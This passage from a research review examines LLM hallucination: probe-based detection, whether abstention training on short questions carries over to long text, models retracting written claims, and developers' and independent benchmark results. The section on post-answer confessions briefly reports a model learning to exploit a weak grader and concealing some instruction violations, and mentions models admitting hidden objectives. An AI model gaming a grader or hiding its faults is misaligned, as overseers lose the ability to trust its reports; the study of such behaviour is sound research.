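The results on long text also conflict. Obeso and colleagues found that perplexity reached 0.76 on LongFact, well above chance. They scored names and dates within the original reply, while Qin and colleagues scored separate claims that a model had extracted from it. Obeso and colleagues also counted entities as invented when the evidence was insufficient, while Qin and colleagues used only claims that the evidence contradicted. These differences may explain some of the conflict.

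In Liang and Wang (2025), *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, entropy again performed at chance on LongFact for Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 0.51 against 0.90 for a linear probe. These figures may be unreliable, because the AUROC and accuracy columns are identical, which suggests a reporting error.

In all three studies, trained detectors beat raw probabilities on long text. Qin and colleagues' probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true claims and on false claims) of 74.4% on LongFact and 77.0% on biographies. Fine-tuning the model to judge claims gave 76.1% and 78.2%. Asking the model for the probability that a claim is correct gave only 53.4% on LongFact, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

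These findings are compatible because activations contain more information than the probabilities the model computes from them. The probability of each possible next fragment of text reflects both the choice of fact and the choice of words. A probe trained on thousands of checked examples can pick out the part of the activations that relates to truth. This signal can be present while the model writes a paragraph yet have little influence on the words. If so, models would mainly need to learn to use the signal, and training them to hedge individual claims, as in *LoGU*, may teach this more directly than training them to refuse to answer altogether.

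### The untested link

No published study appears to have shown that training a model to abstain on short questions changes an internal signal that the model then uses when it writes long text. The available evidence covers only parts of this process.

Fine-tuning can alter such signals. In *SEAT* (2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially had clearly different activations for facts it knew and for invented ones. After the researchers fine-tuned it on new facts, the two sets of activations were harder to tell apart, and the model often answered confidently where it had previously abstained. However, this training taught the model new facts rather than when to decline to answer.

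Obeso and colleagues report what they describe as anecdotal evidence that changing the internal signal can change long text. When they trained probes with adapters and did little to keep the model's behaviour stable, some versions became more likely to acknowledge uncertainty instead of inventing details. Their main training data included long text.

A direct test could start with the paired requests in *UNCLE*. Researchers would record a model's activations just before each requested fact in a paragraph, then train the model to abstain on short questions only and record them again. As the trained model writes, they would replace its activations along the known–unknown direction with those of the untrained model. If the extra hedges disappeared, they would depend on the signal that the training had changed. If the signal had changed but replacing it didn't affect the hedges, they would have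 to come from something else, such as a general tendency to refuse at the start of a reply.

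## Taking back a claim already written

Abstention training on short questions teaches a model to decide whether to answer before it makes a claim. The reply usually ends with the answer, leaving no later text in which the model could express doubt. A biography continues after each claim. A model might write that a botanist was born in 1847 and, two sentences later, that she published her first paper in 1853, when she would have been six. At least one date is wrong, but the model has already written the birth year when the conflict appears and cannot delete it. It can ignore the conflict, change the second date to fit the first, or retract the birth year by adding that it is unsure of it. Retraction means withdrawing or flagging a claim already written.

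### Errors that lead to more errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens when a model commits to an answer too early. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 and ChatGPT opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, then justified the answer. GPT-4 once denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. When the researchers asked about the false justifications in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. They called this snowballing because the first error led the models to make claims they could otherwise reject.

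The questions were well suited to producing this effect because each needed several steps of reasoning, which a model cannot do before its first word. Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and reduced error rates to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. In about 95% of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, it could reject the false claims when asked about them separately.

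The evidence for snowballing in biographies is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that planting errors in GPT-4o's opening sentence hardly changed the accuracy of the rest. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a larger effect in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. To control for topic difficulty, Chakrabarti kept only replies that contained both kinds of claim.

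That control is incomplete, for the same reason that the runs of errors in SLAQ were ambiguous. Suppose a model writes replies of 20 claims each, and no claim influences the next. In half the replies each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, and in the other half a 50% chance. Among replies with both supported and unsupported claims, an unsupported claim would still be about 1.6 times as likely after an unsupported one as after a supported one.

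Chakrabarti also found that the entropy of the model's word probabilities jumped at the first unsupported claim but lost half of that rise within one fragment. Part of the drop probably occurs only because the rest of a name is easy to predict once the model has begun it. Still, a model that relied on this entropy signal to retract claims would have to act at once, since little of the signal would remain a sentence later.

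### How often models withdraw a wrong answer

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested whether models take back wrong answers without being prompted to check them. One set of questions asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a writer born in Oran. The other names a celebrity's parent, such as Joe Jackson, and asks for one of that parent's children.

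They built a separate test for each model:

1. They sampled the model's answers to each question. For a politician born in New York City, one answer was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago.
2. They asked the model separately about each answer, for example where Clinton was born.
3. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's separate replies contradicted the original request. They also kept right answers that passed the separate questions, adding some from reference data.
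4. They placed each answer at the start of the model's reply and had the model continue.

The model could therefore recognise every wrong answer in its test as wrong. The table shows how often it retracted them.

| Model | Profession and birthplace | Celebrity's parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers on the first set. Models' retractions were usually correct, with precision between 77% and 99%.

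These rates depend on the wording of the question. On the first set, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began "Can you name", but only 6% when it ended "Just name one". One reason is that the model often ended its sentence or reply straight after the answer, which happened 74% of the time on the first set. When the researchers added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to go on, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers. The same change made no difference on the celebrity set.

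A model has more room to retract a claim in a paragraph than in a short answer, because the text continues after the claim. But it may not retract more often. After giving a birth year, for example, a paragraph normally moves on to the next fact.

### Belief at the moment of writing

Yang and Jia asked why models don't retract answers they could recognise as wrong. They trained linear probes on models' activations just after right and wrong answers to trivia and science questions, and they call the probe's output the model's momentary belief. On the retraction tests, this output predicted poorly whether an answer was right, but it predicted much better whether the model would retract it. The models mostly kept wrong answers that they internally treated as true at that moment, even though their replies to separate questions contradicted those answers.

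To test whether belief causes retraction, the researchers steered the models by adding or subtracting the average difference in activations between right and wrong trivia answers at the last token of each answer. They also fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The reported rates imply these counts for Llama 3.1 8B on the first set, which has 601 wrong and 601 right answers.

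| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 155 | 17 |
| Steered towards "false" | 557 | 523 |
| Steered towards "true" | 4 | 0 |
| Steered according to a second probe's verdict | 446 | 108 |
| Fine-tuned | 508 | 142 |

Steering towards "false" made the model withdraw nearly everything, so it controls whether the model retracts but doesn't help it choose what to retract. The second probe, trained on the model's own right and wrong answers, provided the basis for that choice. As in other steering experiments, the intervention may also be stronger than anything that occurs in normal use.

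Fine-tuning also improved the model's choice of which answers to withdraw. Afterward, the original probes tracked correctness more closely and steering in the same directions still worked, so Yang and Jia conclude that fine-tuning made the existing belief signal more accurate. But the fine-tuned model withdrew 24% of its right answers, up from 3%. At those rates, a biography with 12 true claims and eight false ones would lose about seven of the false claims and three of the true ones. The training and test questions were also of the same kind. In addition, the model had to give a verdict after every answer, which would make a biography unreadable.

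The study covers short answers, and Yang and Jia leave long text for future work. Their closest test to long text used 188 school mathematics problems that Llama had got wrong. Steering towards "false" around the first mistake led to the right final answer in 37.8% of them, compared with 17.6% for steering the other way.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, points to training data as another cause. Tsui planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, mostly in mathematics problems. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in a model's success rate when the mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovers from a user's mistake 80% of the time would recover from its own 28.4% of the time.

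Adding "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections cut it by 76.0%. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data has no words such as "wait" or "however". The median example had 30 such words in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

Tests with planted mistakes probably overstate how much a model can recover. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The main tests also contained only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model withdraw a right one.

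### Four places to correct an error

| Where the model corrects itself | Can the correction improve later sentences? | Does the reader learn of the doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning before the answer | Yes | Only if the answer mentions it |
| In the text, after the claim | Yes | Yes |
| A second pass over a finished draft | Only if the model rewrites them | Only if the revision marks it |
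| A separate report | No | Only if someone reads the report |

When a model keeps its reasoning hidden, as with CURE's list of claims, the reader doesn't see the wrong date. But the model usually omits the claim without saying so, and Atmakuru and Goyal found that training can reinforce the dropped claim.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections in long text, using Google's Gemma 3 12B and prompts for detailed factual replies. One probe uses the model's activations to find each checkable claim, and another estimates whether the claim is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Reinforcement learning then rewards good retractions and corrections. Two more probes judge them, and the original model checks that they are clear and on topic.

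The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Ten points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself, 13 from the retractions and corrections, and 35 from keeping those in the text while the model wrote the rest. The replies contained 59.1 checkable claims on average, down from 63.6, so the reduction can't have come mainly from writing less. Keeping the corrections in the text may have stopped earlier errors from spreading or made the model more careful in general.

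In another version, the system saved the corrections separately and left the draft unchanged, much like a second pass, and the reduction was 31%. A second pass can correct the botanist's birth year, but it comes too late to stop the model from choosing later dates to fit the error.

Many errors still remained. Of every 100 false claims the trained model wrote, the probes flagged about 56. The model corrected about 12 of these, retracted 20 and mishandled 24. About 15% of the flagged claims were true. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for training the probes and also graded the results, so its mistakes could favour the method. The experiment shows that a model can retract claims inside a long text when something else points them out, but it does not test whether the model would do so unprompted.

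### Reports after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer when a system message requests one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it met each one, and reports any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

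OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke faults such as breaking instructions, exploiting a grader and making things up. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have concealed or missed about 22% of its faults.

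Another experiment deliberately used a weak grader for both the main answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answer, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and reports that almost all the faults missed by confessions occurred when the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is a serious limit for biographies, because a model that mistakes 1847 for the right year won't report the error.

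Models can also admit too much. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to inventing citations on eight of 40 relevant questions without being trained to. Two Qwen models did so once each.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises a more encouraging result for transfer. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Admitting faults after an answer carried over to a different kind of fault, but the result doesn't show that it carries over to single claims in a paragraph.

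Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it with a reward for correct solutions only, in 20 separate runs that differed only in their random seeds. The resulting models solved 34–49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts made the admissions more consistent but somewhat reduced accuracy for models of this size.

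Inserting the paragraph break that came before admissions in the training examples made the model admit failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt wrong did not make admissions any more consistent.

### Would abstention training help?

The argument that abstention training would help models take back claims rests on Yang and Jia's fine-tuning, which made the belief signal more accurate and led to more retractions of wrong answers. Abstention training also uses information about which answers are right, so it might sharpen the same signal. If so, a model trained only on short questions might detect a wrong birth year just after writing it.

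But their fine-tuning taught the model to judge an answer it had already stated, while abstention training mostly teaches it to replace the answer with a refusal. A model can learn that from the question alone, in which case only the opening words of its replies change. The training may also act on the wrong signal, because a model can be unsure of an answer without treating it as false once it has written it. Methods such as Cheng and colleagues' train a model to refuse a question when its sampled answers are not consistently right. In Yang and Jia's tests, three measures of uncertainty, two of them based on repeated sampling, predicted Llama's retractions hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.505–0.533.

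Abstention rewards also give no credit for retraction, so Feng and colleagues' results suggest that how often a model retracts claims could vary by chance between training runs. On the evidence overall, short-question training seems more likely to change whether a model starts an answer than whether it takes one back. No published study appears to have tested this directly.

Comparing how often a model retracts its own claims before and after training could easily mislead. Suppose a model writes eight false claims in a biography and retracts two. After abstention training, it leaves out four of the eight, including the two it used to retract. Its retraction rate falls from 25% to zero, although the number of false claims left standing falls from six to four. Researchers can avoid this problem by having the model continue from the same written claims before and after training, as Yang and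 Jia's design allows. To test long text, they would place those claims inside paragraphs.

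## What tests of deployed assistants show

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, because researchers need to control the training to find out what caused a change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't describe their assistants' training in enough detail for that, so outsiders can only compare what the finished models write. If caution on short questions carried over to longer text, models that decline more short questions should tend to make fewer false claims in paragraphs. Developers report some figures for both formats in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model.

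### Short questions without search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives each model's results on SimpleQA without web search as the share of questions it got right and a "hallucination rate", which here is the share it got wrong. The two never add up to more than 100%, so the remainder is presumably the share the model declined to answer.

Anthropic also tested without search and graded replies as correct, incorrect or unsure, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, so the break-even confidence is 0.5, as in TruthRL. The tests include 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult human-written questions, and ECLeKTic, which covers 12 languages and draws on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The last column of the table is calculated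 from the others.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or unsure | Declined, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 44% | 52% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5-main | SimpleQA | 46% | 47% | 7% | 13% |
| o3 | SimpleQA | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-thinking | SimpleQA | 55% | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 67% |
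| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 32% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ECLeKTic | 32.7% | 12.1% | 55.2% | 82% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so rows for different developers cannot be compared. Among OpenAI's models, only the small reasoning model became much more cautious. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions, while its predecessor, o4-mini, declined almost none. The larger GPT-5-thinking was hardly more cautious than o3.

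Claude Mythos Preview declined to answer 32% of the questions it failed to answer correctly on 100Q-Hard and 82% on ECLeKTic. If abstention differs this much between two sets of short questions, a single short-answer score is a poor predictor of how a model will handle doubt when it writes a biography.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured a 4.2% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on its AA-Omniscience test. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the model also had the highest score on the test, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

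Artificial Analysis, unlike OpenAI, has defined its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all replies that were not fully right. If it still uses that definition, and the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the model got about 56% right and 2% wrong. If the 4.2% is instead a share of all questions, the model got about 58% right and 4% wrong. Either way, about four in ten replies were neither right nor wrong, and most of these were presumably refusals.

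### The same models on longer text

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI measured errors in longer replies in two ways. The first used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, answered with search on. A language model with web access checked the replies for factual errors. OpenAI then calculated the hallucination rate, which is the share of claims with a minor or major error, and counted the replies with at least one major error. The second used LongFact and FActScore prompts, answered both with and without search. The model o3 listed the claims in each reply that were relevant to the prompt, checked them on the web and marked them true, false or unsure.

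The table sets these results beside the short-answer results for each model and its successor.

| Models compared | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: declined | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5-main | 52% → 47% | 4% → 7% | Share of wrong claims 26% lower and 44% fewer replies with a major error, on ChatGPT prompts |
| o3 → GPT-5-thinking | 46% → 40% | 0% → 5% | Share of wrong claims 65% lower and 78% fewer replies with a major error, on ChatGPT prompts; over five times fewer errors on LongFact and *FActScore* |
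| o4-mini → GPT-5-thinking-mini | 75% → 26% | 1% → 52% | Significantly lower error rates on LongFact and *FActScore* |

These percentages are relative changes. A press report, *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), puts the underlying share of wrong claims at 12.9% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for GPT-5.

The grader adds uncertainty, because humans who checked claims it had extracted agreed with its verdicts only 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the humans did. But the grader found errors in only about one claim in ten. If the checked claims were typical, it disagreed with humans more than twice as often as it found an error, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is more accurate.

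For later models, Aigazine reported figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, again on prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of its claims wrong and GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% wrong, while 7.3% and 5.8% of their replies, respectively, contained a major error. The reply-level figures are higher because a reply is counted if it contains even one bad claim.

OpenAI has since changed its test. For the GPT-5.6 system card, it took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, then measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. On the same test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. The table of contents of OpenAI's October card,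 *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists the same test.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. The selection can also favour newer models. A model might not repeat an error if it replied again, so any model that did not produce the flagged replies has an advantage. The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards include no short-answer test, so they can't show whether caution on short questions and accuracy in longer replies changed together.

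The GPT-5.6 card contains one measure of unexpressed doubt. OpenAI had the new model continue a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, judged its reasoning for several kinds of misbehaviour, and predicted 10% less "concealed uncertainty" than with GPT-5.5. This is close to the botanist's case, but the change is small, and OpenAI tested many categories at a lenient significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests. A model's reasoning may also leave out doubts that its activations would reveal.

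Most of these models are no longer the newest. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and three Gemini 4 models, including Carbon, as released that month.

### HalluHard: longer conversations with citations

Developers choose the prompts and graders for their own tests, so independent tests are a useful check. *HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, February 2026) has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, making three turns per conversation. The tested model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims in every turn.

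For law, research and medicine, the judge first checks whether the cited source exists and then whether it supports the claim. It can open web pages and PDFs in full, whereas SAFE uses only search snippets. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and a single one fails the whole reply. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of verdicts about whether a source existed and 87.9% of those about whether it supported the claim.

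| Error rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

On *HalluHard*, search made a large difference in research and medicine, but did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Claude in programming. Error rates were far above the roughly 1% that GPT-5 models reached on LongFact without search. GPT-5 with reasoning, for example, averaged 64.8%. *HalluHard* covers more specialised subjects, and a model without search has to recall the source as well as the fact. An assistant's error rate in long text therefore depends as much on the test as on the model.

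In law, research and medicine, errors became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. In programming, errors became rarer, which they attribute to the questions narrowing from "build this" to "fix this function". In the other subjects, the follow-up questions may have become harder, which would raise the error rate even if models didn't repeat or build on earlier mistakes.

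Fan and colleagues also found that higher reasoning effort on the legal questions produced longer, more detailed replies with more claims, which gave the models more chances to make errors. The judge checked up to five claims per reply. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model and reasoning effort | Claims checked | Error rate | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% | about 588 |
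| GPT-5.2, low | 1,449 | 28.8% | about 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | about 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% | about 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% | about 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | about 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% | about 651 |

Claude's results fit the explanation. Its error rate barely changed, so the extra claims it made at high effort added about 100 errors along with about 170 correct claims. GPT-5.2 made more claims with reasoning than without, but its error rate fell enough that it made fewer errors overall. In 2025, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for o3, which hallucinated 33% of the time in one test, twice as often as o1. OpenAI said o3 made more claims overall, and so more right and more wrong ones, Candid.Technology reported.

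Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions. Some were about made-up artworks and research papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline the made-up items and guess about the obscure ones, although the questions used the same templates. The researchers suggest that models have learned just enough about obscure items to make a guess worthwhile. If so, made-up names are an imperfect substitute for rare ones, contrary to Jung and Gonen's conclusion. GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning than without it, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

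*HalluHard* reports substantially more abstention on its short questions than in the long replies. A deployed assistant would show this pattern if training on short answers failed to teach it to admit doubt in long text. But the short questions were about items chosen to be obscure or invented, while most of the long ones had a good answer, so models had more reason to decline the short ones. *HalluHard* also scores only claims with a citation, so a sentence admitting a gap would probably be left out of its error rate.

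### Other causes of the same pattern

If one of these assistants declined more short questions than its predecessor and also made fewer errors in long text, that could be transfer. It could also have other causes:

- **Better knowledge.** In *HalluHard*, the average error rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. A model that has learned more facts makes fewer errors in a paragraph even if it never admits doubt.
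- **Search.** OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT prompts had search on, while its SimpleQA tests had it off. A model can find the botanist's birth year on the web without recognising that it had not learned it.
- **Direct training on long text.** OpenAI says that it focused especially on reducing hallucinations on complex, open-ended factual prompts. This training would reduce errors in paragraphs whatever the model had learned from short questions.
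- **Omission.** Silently leaving out doubtful claims also lowers the share of wrong ones.

The comparison of o3 with GPT-5-thinking shows that a model can make fewer errors in long text without becoming much more cautious on short questions. GPT-5-thinking declined only five percentage points more of the SimpleQA questions than o3, and its share of wrong answers was about an eighth lower. On LongFact and *FActScore*, it made over four fifths fewer errors, with search on or off. Neither search nor the small rise in abstention can therefore explain the whole improvement. Better knowledge is also unlikely to be the main cause, since the two models got almost the same share of SimpleQA questions right. Direct training on long text fits best, although the well-known topics common in LongFact may need different knowledge from SimpleQA's questions.

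This doesn't show that transfer fails in commercial models. GPT-5-thinking-mini learned to decline many more short questions and also improved on long text, and some of the long-text improvement could have carried over from short answers. To find out, a developer would have to run a controlled experiment like the one in *UNCLE*, with search off.

### How readers handle doubt in long replies

The developers' tests measure what a model writes, but not how readers use it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to read three long replies each, including a biography, and mark anything that seemed uncertain. Exact dates, names and numbers often made them suspicious, as did vague wording. They usually searched the web to check a specific detail, and asked the model again when a passage was vague. When they doubted a whole passage, they rarely checked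 each claim, and instead ignored the passage or had the model rewrite it.

Methods such as CURE can drop a precise claim and keep a vaguer one. The reader then loses the kind of detail that prompts people to check an outside source.

Mei and colleagues then built a tool, also called U-Lens, that highlights doubtful passages, ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check. A separate program estimates the doubt, mostly from signals such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and does not rely on hedges in the text. In the main experiment, 18 people aged 18 to 26 each checked two replies by Qwen3-8B, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to choose five items to check in each reply and then write a note for a colleague.

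| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts on the items checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The difference in correct verdicts was not significant, but the other three differences were. The study was small, and two people's records may be missing, because some of these averages are possible with 16 people but not with 18. Both displays used the same estimates of doubt for single sentences, so the improvement probably came mainly from pointing to the doubtful part of a sentence and ranking what to check. This suggests that hedging individual claims works better than a general warning or a single confidence score per sentence, which *LoVeC* uses.

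Thirteen participants said the tool drew their attention to details they would have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. Readers evidently overlook many plausible errors, so OpenAI's collection of conversations in which users flagged errors probably contains too few such errors.

Marking some statements as doubtful can also make readers less careful about the rest. Six participants worried about fragmented reading or about missing errors in unmarked text. One said of an unmarked sentence that contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". In the paragraphs that the short-trained Llama wrote for *UNCLE*, facts that were wrong or missing without any sign of doubt outnumbered those it expressed doubt about by more than three to one, and a reader who checked only the hedges would miss them.
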